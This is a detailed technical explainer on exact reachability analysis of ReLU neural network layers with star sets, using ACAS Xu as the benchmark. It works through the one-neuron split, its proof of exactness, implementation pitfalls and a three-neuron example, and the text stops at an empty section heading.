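# Exact computation of a ReLU layer on star sets by splitting neuron by neuron

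## What the computation starts from and what it must return

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that it behaves as required on every input in some region, not only on the inputs that have been tested. One way is to compute all the outputs the network can produce from that region and check whether any are unacceptable. For networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), an algorithm can compute these outputs exactly, as a finite collection of polytopes (bounded regions with flat sides), by working through one layer at a time and, within each layer, one neuron at a time. Nearly all the difficulty is in computing the outputs of a single layer.

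### Layers and reachable sets

A feed-forward network passes a vector through a sequence of layers, each with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b. Given an input x, a layer first computes Wx + b, which has one entry per neuron, called the neuron's pre-activation. It then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry, which leaves positive pre-activations unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the next layer's input.

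For example, Tran, Musau and colleagues use a layer with two inputs and three neurons in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. The rows of W are (2, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1), and b = (0.5, −1, −0.5). For the input (1, 1), the pre-activations are (2.5, −1, 1.5) and the output is (2.5, 0, 1.5).

Verification replaces the single input with a set I of inputs. For the small layer, I could contain every input whose two coordinates lie between 0 and 2. The layer's reachable set is {ReLU(Wx + b) | x ∈ I}, the set of all outputs that inputs in I produce. Sampling cannot list this set because I contains infinitely many points. In a deeper network, the reachable set of each layer is the input set of the next.

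### The star

A computer needs a finite description of such a set, preferably one that a layer's arithmetic changes in a simple way. A star set, or star, is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩. The centre c is a point in n-dimensional space. The basis matrix V has n rows and m columns, and its columns are the basis vectors. The predicate P is a list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d on m numbers α = (α₁, …, αₘ), the predicate variables. The star represents the set

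{ c + Vα | Cα ≤ d }.

Each point of the star is the centre plus the sum of the basis vectors, each scaled by its αᵢ, for some α that satisfies the predicate.

The square of inputs between 0 and 2 becomes a star with c = (1, 1), V the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the predicate −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. Written as Cα ≤ d, the predicate has a matrix C with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and every entry of d is 1. For any other box, c contains the midpoints of the intervals, V is the diagonal matrix of their half-widths, and each αᵢ again ranges from −1 to 1. The conversion is even simpler for a general polytope Ax ≤ b, as Bak and Duggirala (2017) point out in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*. The origin serves as the centre, the unit vectors as the basis, and the original inequalities as the predicate, with each xᵢ renamed αᵢ. The same set therefore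 has many descriptions as a star, and the choice of description does not affect the result of the computation.

Despite their name, the "basis" vectors need not be linearly independent, and there can be more or fewer of them than there are dimensions. The "centre" also need not be in the middle of the set, or even in the set.

### Three operations

The layer computation needs only three operations on stars, and each reduces to a line of algebra.

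A layer first computes the affine map Wx + b. Substituting x = c + Vα gives W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α, so the image is the star with centre Wc + b, basis matrix WV and the same predicate. For the small layer, the new centre is (2.5, −1, 1.5), the new basis matrix is W because V was the identity, and the four inequalities on α are unchanged. The set is now in three-dimensional space but still has two predicate variables.

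The next operation is intersection with a halfspace Hx ≤ g, the points on one side of a flat boundary. Substituting x = c + Vα gives H(c + Vα) ≤ g, or (HV)α ≤ g − Hc. The intersection therefore keeps c and V and adds this constraint to the predicate. For example, restricting the input square to points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 adds α₁ + α₂ ≤ −1. This excludes α = 0, so the centre (1, 1) lies outside the star, which is harmless.

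The last operation tests whether a star is empty, because repeated cuts can remove every point. Every α that satisfies the predicate yields a point, and every point comes from such an α. A star is therefore empty exactly when its predicate is infeasible, meaning that no α satisfies all of its constraints. If the cut on the square had been x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, the added constraint would have been α₁ + α₂ ≤ −3. Since α₁ and α₂ are each at least −1, their sum is at least −2, so the star would have been empty.

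One can see this by inspection when there are two variables, but more variables and dozens of constraints require a linear program, or LP. An LP consists of unknown numbers, a list of linear inequalities they must satisfy, and a linear expression to minimize or maximize. "Linear" means that the unknowns are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together, so there are no squares, products of two unknowns, or either-or conditions. A solver returns the best value and a point that attains it, or reports that no point satisfies the inequalities or that the expression can be improved without limit.

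The standard solution procedure is the simplex method. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is an early verifier for ReLU networks built on this method. The first phase of simplex looks for any point that satisfies the inequalities, and the second improves that point until the expression reaches its optimum. Testing a star for emptiness requires only the first phase, while finding the exact range of one coordinate requires both, once for the minimum and once for the maximum.

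A ReLU imposes an either-or condition because its output equals either the pre-activation or zero. Linear programs don't allow such conditions, so an LP solver cannot handle the whole layer at once.

### The task, and why one star will not do

The task for one layer is as follows. Given a star Θ = ⟨c, V, P⟩, a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, return a finite list of stars Θ₁, …, Θₖ such that

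Θ₁ ∪ … ∪ Θₖ = { ReLU(Wx + b) | x ∈ Θ }.

The returned stars may touch or overlap, but their union must equal the set of outputs the layer produces from Θ. Every output must lie in at least one returned star, since a missed output might be one that violates a safety requirement. Every point in a returned star must also be an output that some input in Θ produces, since a spurious point can raise a false alarm. Methods that over-approximate keep the first guarantee but give up the second to run faster.

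k cannot always be 1, because a star with linear constraints is convex and the output set of a ReLU layer may not be. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Affine maps preserve this property, but ReLU generally destroys it. In the small layer, the input (2, 0) gives the output (4.5, 1, 1.5), and the input (0, 2) gives (0.5, 0, 1.5). The midpoint of these outputs is (2.5, 0.5, 1.5). The first neuron gives 2.5 only when x₁ = 1, and the third then gives 1.5 only when x₂ = 1. But the input (1, 1) gives (2.5, 0, 1.5). The midpoint is therefore unreachable, so the reachable set is not convex and no single star can equal it. A single star could enclose the set, but it would also contain that midpoint and many other unreachable points.

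One star is sometimes enough. If every neuron's pre-activation keeps one sign over the whole star, the layer acts as a single affine map. The image can also happen to be convex when signs change. For example, ReLU maps the square [−1, 1]² to [0, 1]², although both coordinates change sign. But a layer's weights normally tilt and shear the set before ReLU acts on it, and then the image is not convex.

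Because the ReLU bends at zero, the exact method splits the star wherever a pre-activation can take either sign. The ReLU is then affine on each part, but the number of stars can grow exponentially. The predicate variables keep their meaning throughout, so the α that gives a point in an output star also gives, with the original c and V, an input that produces that point. An unacceptable output can therefore be traced to an input that causes it.

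### Where the method came from

Before stars were used on neural networks, Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) introduced them in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems* for physical systems that follow linear differential equations. They observed that the centre and basis vectors of such a set change over time, but the predicate does not. For a system with n dimensions, n + 1 simulations are therefore enough to find the reachable set at a given moment, one for the centre and one for each basis vector. Their definition allowed predicates of any shape, including discs, but at most n basis vectors. Bak and Duggirala removed the limit on basis vectors and restricted the predicate to linear constraints, which is the form that neural network verifiers use now.

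Exact methods for ReLU layers began separately, with polytopes in their usual form as lists of inequalities on x. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, enumerated all 2ⁿ sign combinations of n pre-activations and collected the resulting polyhedra, noting that their union is "essentially non-convex". In 2019, Tran, Musau and colleagues instead processed the layer one neuron at a time. They first used linear programs to find each pre-activation's range, so that neurons that can never be negative need no further computation.

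The affine map still required a lot of computation. When a set is described by a list of inequalities on its points, applying W requires computing a new list for the image. If W has no inverse, as in the small layer, where W has three rows and two columns, this involves eliminating variables, which can multiply the number of inequalities. For a star, the same step is a matrix product.

In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues switched from polytopes to stars later in 2019, keeping the neuron-by-neuron scheme. They ran both versions on 17 verification problems, with 90 processor cores for each. The polytope version finished ten within its one-hour limit, and on those ten the star version was about 36 to 80 times faster. The polytope version ran out of time on the other seven. The star version finished six of those in 77 seconds or less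 and the last in about 25 minutes. Since the splitting scheme is essentially the same in both, most of the gain probably comes from the representation.

The core of the method has changed little since. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) restate the star operations with proofs and extend the exact scheme to other piecewise linear activation functions in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*. They also allow unbounded input sets and find that the exact steps need no change. NNV, the verification tool that grew out of the 2019 work, still has the same definition and exact mode, according to its documentation (VeriVITAL, *Star Set Reachability*).

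### The ACAS Xu benchmark

Those 17 problems came from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most of the evidence about exact splitting comes from tests on this system. An early prototype replaced a very large lookup table with 45 neural networks, which Katz and colleagues turned into a verification benchmark. Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until vertical separation is lost, which has nine.

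Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in all, and five outputs. The outputs score five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. These networks are tiny by the standards of those in use, and having only five inputs makes them well suited to stars. A box of inputs needs at most five predicate variables, and exact splitting never adds any, so a star deep inside the network still has at most five, even though it lies in a 50-dimensional space.

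In this benchmark, a property is a set of constraints on the inputs together with a requirement on the outputs. Property φ₃ covers an intruder that is directly ahead and closing in. The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly head-on. One's own aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the lowest score.

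φ₃ is violated when the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores, which gives four linear inequalities on the outputs. The check intersects each output star with those four halfspaces and tests whether the result is empty, using the same operations as the layer itself. The property holds if every intersection is empty.

ACAS Xu later became a regular benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists nnenum, whose core method is reachability with star sets, as an entrant. The benchmark is also used in commercial software. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, in the company's documentation since release R2026a, covers all of the competition's ACAS Xu properties.

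## Splitting a star at one neuron

After the affine map, a layer's star ⟨c, V, P⟩ contains vectors of pre-activations, with one coordinate per neuron. The exact method then replaces every negative coordinate with zero, one coordinate at a time. Let ReLUᵢ be the function that replaces coordinate xᵢ of a vector x with max(0, xᵢ) and leaves the others unchanged. Tran and colleagues call the corresponding operation on stars stepReLU.

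On a star, every coordinate is a linear expression in the predicate variables. If rᵢ is row i of V, then

xᵢ = cᵢ + rᵢα.

Each column of V is a basis vector and gives the effect of one predicate variable on all the coordinates. Row i gives the effect of all the predicate variables on coordinate i, so the step for neuron i needs only that row and the entry cᵢ.

A star with two neurons illustrates the step. Let c = (−1, 0), let V have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let α₁ and α₂ each range from −1 to 1. Then x₁ = −1 + α₁ + α₂ and x₂ = α₁ − α₂. The star is a square with corners at (−3, 0), (−1, 2), (1, 0) and (−1, −2).

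### Three cases

Suppose linear programs or a faster estimate give a lower bound l and an upper bound u on xᵢ over the star. The signs of l and u determine how to process neuron i.

If l ≥ 0, neuron i is on everywhere in the star. ReLUᵢ changes nothing, and the star stays as it is.

If u ≤ 0, neuron i is off everywhere, so it always outputs zero. The step, called projection to zero, sets cᵢ and every entry of row i to zero, which makes xᵢ = 0 for every α. The predicate needs no new constraint because every allowed α already gave xᵢ ≤ 0 before the projection.

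If l < 0 < u, the star has to split. On one side xᵢ ≥ 0, which means cᵢ + rᵢα ≥ 0. The predicate stores its constraints in the form "≤", so this becomes −rᵢα ≤ cᵢ. On the other side xᵢ ≤ 0, which means rᵢα ≤ −cᵢ. The two pieces are

Θ⁺ = ⟨c, V, P and −rᵢα ≤ cᵢ⟩

Θ⁻ = ⟨c, V, P and rᵢα ≤ −cᵢ⟩.

ReLUᵢ leaves Θ⁺ unchanged and projects Θ⁻ by setting the i-th coordinate of each point to zero. Let M be the identity matrix with its i-th diagonal entry set to zero. The step returns Θ⁺ and MΘ⁻, where MΘ⁻ has centre Mc, basis matrix MV and the predicate of Θ⁻.

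In the example, x₁ runs from −3 to 1, so neuron 1 is unstable. The positive piece gets the constraint −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1 and is a triangle with corners (0, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The negative piece gets α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 and is the rest of the square, a pentagon. Projection onto the line x₁ = 0 turns the pentagon into the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2). The result is this segment with the triangle attached to its middle, which is not convex.

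In code, the constraint for the negative piece has to be built from row i before that row is set to zero. Afterwards the same formula gives 0 ≤ 0, which excludes nothing, so the piece would also contain points whose pre-activation was positive and was wrongly set to zero. The two pieces also need separate copies of c and V. With a shallow copy, both pieces would share one V, and zeroing the row in one would zero it in the other. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, give pseudocode that makes a deep copy of the star, adds the two constraints, and then projects the copy.

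Each neuron also has to be checked against its own bounds. The 2019 algorithm by Tran and colleagues first lists the neurons with a negative lower bound and then loops over that list. As printed, the loop's first pass uses the bounds of the layer's first neuron instead of those of the first neuron on the list. In the small three-neuron layer, neuron 1 never falls below 0.5, so the list starts with neuron 2. Code that copies the printed loop would apply neuron 1's bounds to neuron 2, treat neuron 2 as always on, and let negative values through. Looking up the bounds by neuron number fixes this.

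### Why the two pieces are exactly the image

The claim is that ReLUᵢ(Θ) = Θ⁺ ∪ MΘ⁻. The proof has to show that no output is missing and that none is spurious.

Every output y = ReLUᵢ(x), where x = c + Vα is in the star, lies in one of the two returned stars. If xᵢ ≥ 0, then α satisfies −rᵢα ≤ cᵢ, so x is in Θ⁺ and y = x. If xᵢ ≤ 0, then α satisfies rᵢα ≤ −cᵢ, so x is in Θ⁻ and y = Mx.

Conversely, take a point x of Θ⁺. It belongs to Θ and has xᵢ ≥ 0, so ReLUᵢ(x) = x and the point is a genuine output. A point of MΘ⁻ has the form Mx for some x in Θ with xᵢ ≤ 0. For such an x, ReLUᵢ(x) = Mx, so this point is a genuine output too. ∎

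Points with xᵢ = 0 can lie in both pieces without changing the result, because keeping a zero and setting it to zero give the same value. The union is therefore the same whether the negative piece uses xᵢ < 0, as Tran and colleagues write it, or xᵢ ≤ 0, as Bak and colleagues do.

The proof doesn't use l and u, which serve only to avoid unnecessary splits. If the bounds are valid but loose, the step may split a star that didn't need it. One piece then has no points, or only points with xᵢ = 0, and the union is still correct. Bounds that are too tight can make the result wrong. If l is computed as 0 when the true minimum is −0.1, the step leaves the star unchanged, and the output still contains points with negative xᵢ.

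### One coordinate at a time, in any order

ReLUᵢ applies ReLU to coordinate i and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. Applying ReLU₁ through ReLUₙ in order therefore gives the layer's ReLU. The same holds for sets. The image of a union is the union of the images, so if one step produces two stars, the next step can process each separately. Since every step is exact, the final list of stars is exact.

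The order of the neurons does not affect the final set, because applying ReLUᵢ and then ReLUⱼ to any vector gives the same result as applying them in the reverse order. Zeroing row i leaves row j and cⱼ unchanged, so neuron j's constraint is the same whether we process neuron j before or after neuron i.

A formula for the whole layer shows where the steps end up. In the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), each activation pattern corresponds to a diagonal matrix, here called D, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The points of the star with that pattern satisfy (I − 2D)x ≤ 0, which reads −xᵢ ≤ 0 for a neuron that is on and xᵢ ≤ 0 for one that is off. Substituting x = c + Vα turns this into constraints on α:

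(I − 2D)Vα ≤ (2D − I)c.

The output star for the pattern has centre Dc, basis matrix DV, and the original predicate plus these constraints. Here c and V are the centre and basis matrix before any ReLU step, and D is the product of the matrices M for the neurons that are off. The order of multiplication doesn't matter because the matrices are diagonal.

The survey's implementation of exact reachability, written for polytopes, applies the formula directly by looping over all 2ⁿ patterns and testing each for emptiness. For a layer of 50 neurons, that is about 10¹⁵ tests, even if only a handful of patterns occur. The neuron-by-neuron scheme drops a pattern as soon as its first few signs cannot occur together, and it adds no constraint for a neuron that is stable on the current star.

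The order of splitting can still affect the amount of computation. A neuron that is unstable on the whole star may be stable on both pieces of an earlier split, so one order may need more linear programs than another or leave a star with more redundant constraints. Neurons can be reordered only within a layer. The next layer's weights mix the coordinates, so every ReLU in the current layer must be applied before those weights.

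This reasoning doesn't depend on the sets being stars. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same composition of one-neuron steps with another set representation, each time picking a neuron whose boundary xᵢ = 0 cuts the set. The choice of representation affects how much computation is needed.

### What a split costs

A split adds one row to C and one entry to d in each of the two pieces. The centre and the basis matrix keep their sizes, and α gets no new entries.

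Tran and colleagues turn this into a bound for a whole network. Suppose the input star has m predicate variables and p constraints, the network has N neurons, and the safety requirement has s linear constraints. Then each final emptiness test is a linear program with at most N + p + s constraints in m unknowns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, its input box has ten sides, and property φ₃ contributes four inequalities. The largest possible test therefore has 314 constraints in five unknowns.

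The same is true of every linear program solved in the process. A wider layer adds rows to V, so there are more ranges to compute and possibly more splits, but the number of unknowns in each linear program stays the same.

The number of unknowns in each linear program depends on how many inputs can vary independently, which may be far fewer than the network has. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) test networks on images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Their attack darkens only pixels above a brightness threshold, on average 15 to 25 of them depending on the threshold. The input set therefore needs only one predicate variable per darkened pixel. If all 784 pixels could vary independently, every linear program would have 784 unknowns.

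The over-approximate version of the star method never splits a star. Instead, it adds a predicate variable and three constraints for each unstable neuron, so on an ACAS Xu network the single star could end up with 305 variables and 910 constraints.

Projection to zero takes even less computation, because it overwrites only row i and one entry of c. That is m + 1 numbers, or six for ACAS Xu.

For a polytope stored only as a list of inequalities on x, the same projection is real work. Setting x₁ to zero means keeping every combination of the other coordinates that some value of x₁ allowed, so the algorithm has to eliminate x₁ from the inequalities. The standard way, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, pairs each upper bound on x₁ with each lower bound. In the example, the negative piece satisfies

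x₁ ≤ 1 − x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, x₁ ≤ 0, x₁ ≥ x₂ − 3, x₁ ≥ −x₂ − 3.

Pairing three upper bounds with two lower bounds gives six inequalities. Two are always true, two restrict x₂ to between −3 and 3, and the last two restrict it to between −2 and 2, so only the last two are needed. With 20 bounds of each kind, a single projection would produce 400 inequalities, and the algorithm would have to find and remove the redundant ones before the list grew further.

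The alternative is to convert the polytope to a list of its corners, set the coordinate to zero in each, and convert back. The survey's code applies affine maps to polytopes this way. The conversions can take a lot of computation, since a box in 50 dimensions has 100 inequalities but about 10¹⁵ corners.

A star avoids the problem because its inequalities are on α and stay there after x₁ has become zero, so nothing has to be eliminated. In the example, a pentagon of α values now maps onto one segment. Many different α therefore give the same output, which is harmless.

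### Zero the row, not the column

In its NNV documentation, VeriVITAL tells the reader to "set the corresponding generator column to zero" on the negative piece, but it is the corresponding row that should be zeroed. The same page defines the generators, or basis vectors, as the columns of V. Zeroing a column removes one basis vector from the star, which can change every coordinate, while xᵢ still varies with the other predicate variables.

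For the two-neuron star, zeroing column 1 of the basis matrix instead of row 1 gives the wrong set on the negative piece. The correct matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), and the piece is the segment from (0, −2) to (0, 2). Zeroing column 1 gives rows (0, 1) and (0, −1). Even if the code correctly sets the centre to (0, 0), the points are then (α₂, −α₂), which form a diagonal segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1).

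This segment is wrong because it contains (−1, 1), although a ReLU never outputs a negative number, and lacks (0, 2), which the pre-activation (−1, 2) produces. Since x₂ never exceeds 1 on either piece of the faulty result, a verifier would wrongly prove that x₂ stays below 1.5 when it can reach 2.

The mistake is easy to miss because it doesn't change the result in some natural test cases. If V is square and diagonal, row i and column i have the same single non-zero entry, so zeroing either gives the same matrix. The worked figure in the 2019 paper by Tran and colleagues uses such a star, the square [−1, 1]² with the identity as V. An input box stored in the usual way also has a diagonal V, and only multiplying by the layer's weights makes it non-diagonal. In an ACAS Xu layer, V has 50 rows and five columns, so neurons 6 to 50 have no corresponding column to zero.

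The notation may partly explain this mistake. Tran and colleagues write M column by column, as [e₁ … eᵢ₋₁ 0 eᵢ₊₁ … eₙ], where eⱼ is the j-th unit vector, so the zero column stands out. But M multiplies V from the left, so MV has a zero row, whereas VM would have a zero column.

Images make the right operation easier to picture. In an ImageStar, the centre and the basis vectors are themselves images, and projecting a pixel to zero blanks that pixel in every one of them. In the example that Tran and colleagues give for ImageStars, a pixel with value −1 + α becomes 0 + α × 0 on the negative piece. (Their text gives the condition for the positive piece as α ≤ 1, a misprint for α ≥ 1.)

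You can catch this mistake and the earlier ones by choosing a star whose V is not diagonal, drawing random values of α that satisfy its predicate, and computing ReLUᵢ(c + Vα) directly for each. Each α must satisfy the predicate of at least one returned star, and every returned star whose predicate it satisfies must map it to the point computed directly.

### Other piecewise-linear functions

The step needs little change for other activation functions made of straight segments. Leaky ReLU keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by a small constant γ. Antal and colleagues split the star as before and then multiply cᵢ and row i by γ on the negative piece. Ordinary ReLU is the case γ = 0. With γ = 0.1, the negative piece of the example is no longer flat. Its far corner (−3, 0) moves to (−0.3, 0), and its edge along x₁ = 0 stays in place.

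The general rule produces one piece for each straight segment of the function. For a segment where the function equals ax + b, the algorithm restricts the star to points with xᵢ in that segment's interval, which takes at most two constraints, then multiplies row i by a and replaces cᵢ with acᵢ + b. It discards empty pieces. Hard tanh, for example, returns −1 below −1, x between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1, so one neuron can produce three stars. On the two outer pieces, row i becomes zero and cᵢ becomes −1 or 1.

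Antal and colleagues also allow functions that jump, such as the unit step, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. The boundary then needs more care than it does for ReLU, because the only correct output at xᵢ = 0 is 1. If both pieces include the boundary, the lower piece can contain outputs that no input produces.

Existing tools cover several of these functions. Tran, Choi and colleagues list leaky ReLU, Satlin and Satlins alongside ReLU in *StarV*. Satlin clips its input to the range from 0 to 1, and Satlins to the range from −1 to 1. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) lists convolution and batch normalization among the layers for which NNV's exact mode works. Both layers are affine after training, so they need no split.

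Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region of an image, is also piecewise linear, but it compares coordinates with one another instead of with a fixed number, so the cut depends on the difference between two coordinates. In an example from the ImageStar paper, the candidates for the maximum are 4 + α and 3. The piece with α ≥ −1 keeps 4 + α, and the piece with α ≤ −1 keeps 3.

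Sigmoid and tanh curve everywhere, so no finite set of cuts makes them linear on each piece. Antal and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for most networks that use them, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

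## A whole layer worked through with numbers

The algorithm processes a layer by applying the one-neuron step to each neuron in turn and passing the resulting stars to the next. Tran and colleagues illustrate the step on the square [−1, 1]², but their figure covers only the first of two neurons, and they label its result "incomplete". The example here starts from the same square and works through all three neurons of a small layer.

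### The procedure

The input is a list of stars, because the previous layer may have returned more than one. Given this list, a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, the 2019 algorithm by Tran and colleagues has these steps:

1. Take one star ⟨c, V, P⟩ from the input list and map it to ⟨Wc + b, WV, P⟩.
2. Find the lower bound lᵢ and the upper bound uᵢ of every pre-activation on the mapped star.
3. List the neurons with lᵢ < 0.
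4. Start a working list that contains only the mapped star.
5. For the first neuron from step 3, apply the one-neuron step to every star in the working list. Collect the results in a new list, which becomes the working list. Do the same for each remaining neuron.
6. Add the final working list to the layer's output, and return to step 1 for the next input star.

The list in step 3 leaves out only the neurons that are on everywhere. It includes neurons that are off everywhere because their coordinates must still be projected to zero. Different input stars never interact, so Tran and colleagues process them in parallel.

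The new list in step 5 prevents an endless loop. If a program instead appends each projected star to the list it is looping over, it will later process that star again for the same neuron. If it reuses the bounds from step 2, the test l < 0 < u succeeds again and the program splits the star again. Row i and cᵢ are now zero, so both new constraints are 0 ≤ 0 and remove nothing. The program therefore appends another full copy of the star each time and never reaches the end of the list.

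### The mapped star

The input star has centre (0, 0), the identity as its basis matrix, and the predicate −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The predicate variables are therefore the inputs themselves: α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂. The layer computes three pre-activations, here called z to keep them apart from the inputs:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, z₃ = x₁ − 0.5.

So W has rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), and b = (0, 0, −0.5). Step 1 produces this star:

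- c = (0, 0, −0.5)
- V has rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0)
- C has rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)
- d = (1, 1, 1, 1)

For step 2, z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2, and z₃ ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. All three neurons can be negative, so all three go on the list. (This also means that the indexing slip in the printed loop does no harm here.)

### Neuron 1

Neuron 1 is unstable, so the star splits along the line α₁ + α₂ = 0. The star with neuron 1 on is:

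- c = (0, 0, −0.5)
- V has rows (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0)
- C has rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, −1)
- d = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0)

The star with neuron 1 off is:

- c = (0, 0, −0.5)
- V has rows (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 0)
- C has rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 1)
- d = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0)

Projection to zero has changed only the first row of V, because the first entry of c was zero already.

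### Neuron 2

The working list now has two stars, and z₂ still runs from −2 to 2 on each. The corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1) of the square give these extremes, and they belong to both stars because they lie on the line of the first cut. Each star therefore splits again, this time along α₁ − α₂ = 0.

Each star's name is its activation pattern so far, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Star 10 has neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. Every star keeps the square's four rows of C and four entries of d, so the table lists only what the splits have added below them.

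| Star | c | Rows of V | Rows added to C | Entries added to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | (0, 0, −0.5) | (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) | (−1, −1), (−1, 1) | 0, 0 |
| 10 | (0, 0, −0.5) | (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) | (−1, −1), (1, −1) | 0, 0 |
| 01 | (0, 0, −0.5) | (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | 0, 0 |
| 00 | (0, 0, −0.5) | (0, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 0, 0 |

The two cuts run along the diagonals of the square and divide it into four triangles that meet at the origin. Star 11 comes from the triangle on the right, star 10 from the top, star 01 from the bottom and star 00 from the left.

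### Neuron 3

z₃ is still α₁ − 0.5 on every star, but its range now depends on the star's triangle. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5 on star 11, and from −1.5 to 0.5 on stars 10 and 01. These three stars split along α₁ = 0.5.

The predicate of star 00, by contrast, contains α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0. Adding these gives 2α₁ ≤ 0, so α₁ is at most 0 and z₃ is at most −0.5. Neuron 3 is therefore off throughout the star, and the only step needed is to project z₃ to zero. Antal and colleagues describe such a case as a split in which one of the two stars is empty.

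The star count has gone from 1 to 2 to 4 to 7. These are the layer's output stars, again with only the additions to C and d:

| Star | c | Rows of V | Rows added to C | Entries added to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | (0, 0, −0.5) | (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 0) | (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0) | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| 110 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1), (1, −1), (0, 0) | (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 0) | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 101 | (0, 0, −0.5) | (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) | (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 0) | 0, 0, −0.5 |
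| 100 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0) | (−1, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0) | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 011 | (0, 0, −0.5) | (0, 0), (1, −1), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0) | 0, 0, −0.5 |
| 010 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, −1), (0, 0) | (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, 0) | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 000 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 0, 0 |

Neuron 3 is the first neuron whose entry in c was not zero. A program that projects the row but not the centre therefore computes neurons 1 and 2 correctly in this example, but returns −0.5 as the third output on stars 110, 100, 010 and 000.

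Six of the stars now have seven constraints, many of them redundant. The region of star 110, for instance, is a triangle fully described by three constraints, so the square's original four are unnecessary. The redundant constraints don't affect the result, but every later linear program on that star includes them unless the software removes them.

### Seven stars or eight

The algorithm as Tran and colleagues published it would return eight stars here, because it computes the bounds once, in step 2, and uses them for every star in the working list. On the mapped star, z₃ ranged from −1.5 to 0.5, so the algorithm treats neuron 3 as unstable on star 00 too and splits that star.

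The eighth star, 001, has centre (0, 0, −0.5), a basis matrix with rows (0, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), and these three constraints in addition to the square's four:

α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0, −α₁ ≤ −0.5.

Adding the first two constraints to twice the third gives 0 ≤ −1, so no α satisfies all three and the star is empty. Star 000 also has the constraint α₁ ≤ 0.5, which is redundant because α₁ is already at most 0 in this star.

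The initial bounds may be loose on later stars, but they remain valid because a split only removes points from a star and projecting one coordinate doesn't change the others. The result is therefore still exact. However, unless the program tests for the empty star, that star goes on to the next layer and takes up computation there.

Other versions of the algorithm recompute the bounds for each star. In *pyNeVer*, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella present a verification tool with nearly the same layer loop as that of Tran and colleagues, but it bounds the current neuron separately on every star in the working list. Masara's thesis, which extends the method to leaky ReLU and other functions, also computes the bounds inside the loop over stars. Bak and colleagues process one star at one neuron at a time, so their sign test always applies to the current star. All three versions would return seven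 stars.

Each neuron needs two linear programs, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, so bounding the three neurons once takes six. Bounding them again on each star takes 14, because there is one star at neuron 1, two at neuron 2 and four at neuron 3. But using only the initial bounds produces eight final stars, one of which is empty, and testing all eight to find it also brings the total to 14. Those eight linear programs only test feasibility, so they take less computation. The choice hardly matters for a layer this small. In a wide layer, each unnecessary split can lead to further ones, so the empty stars can multiply before the layer is finished.

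Processing the neurons in another order gives the same seven stars. In the order 3, 1, 2, the number of stars again goes 1, 2, 4, 7, but the last step now handles neuron 2. The one star it doesn't split has neuron 3 on and neuron 1 off. In that star, α₁ is at least 0.5 and α₂ is at most −0.5, so z₂ is at least 1.

### The shape of the output

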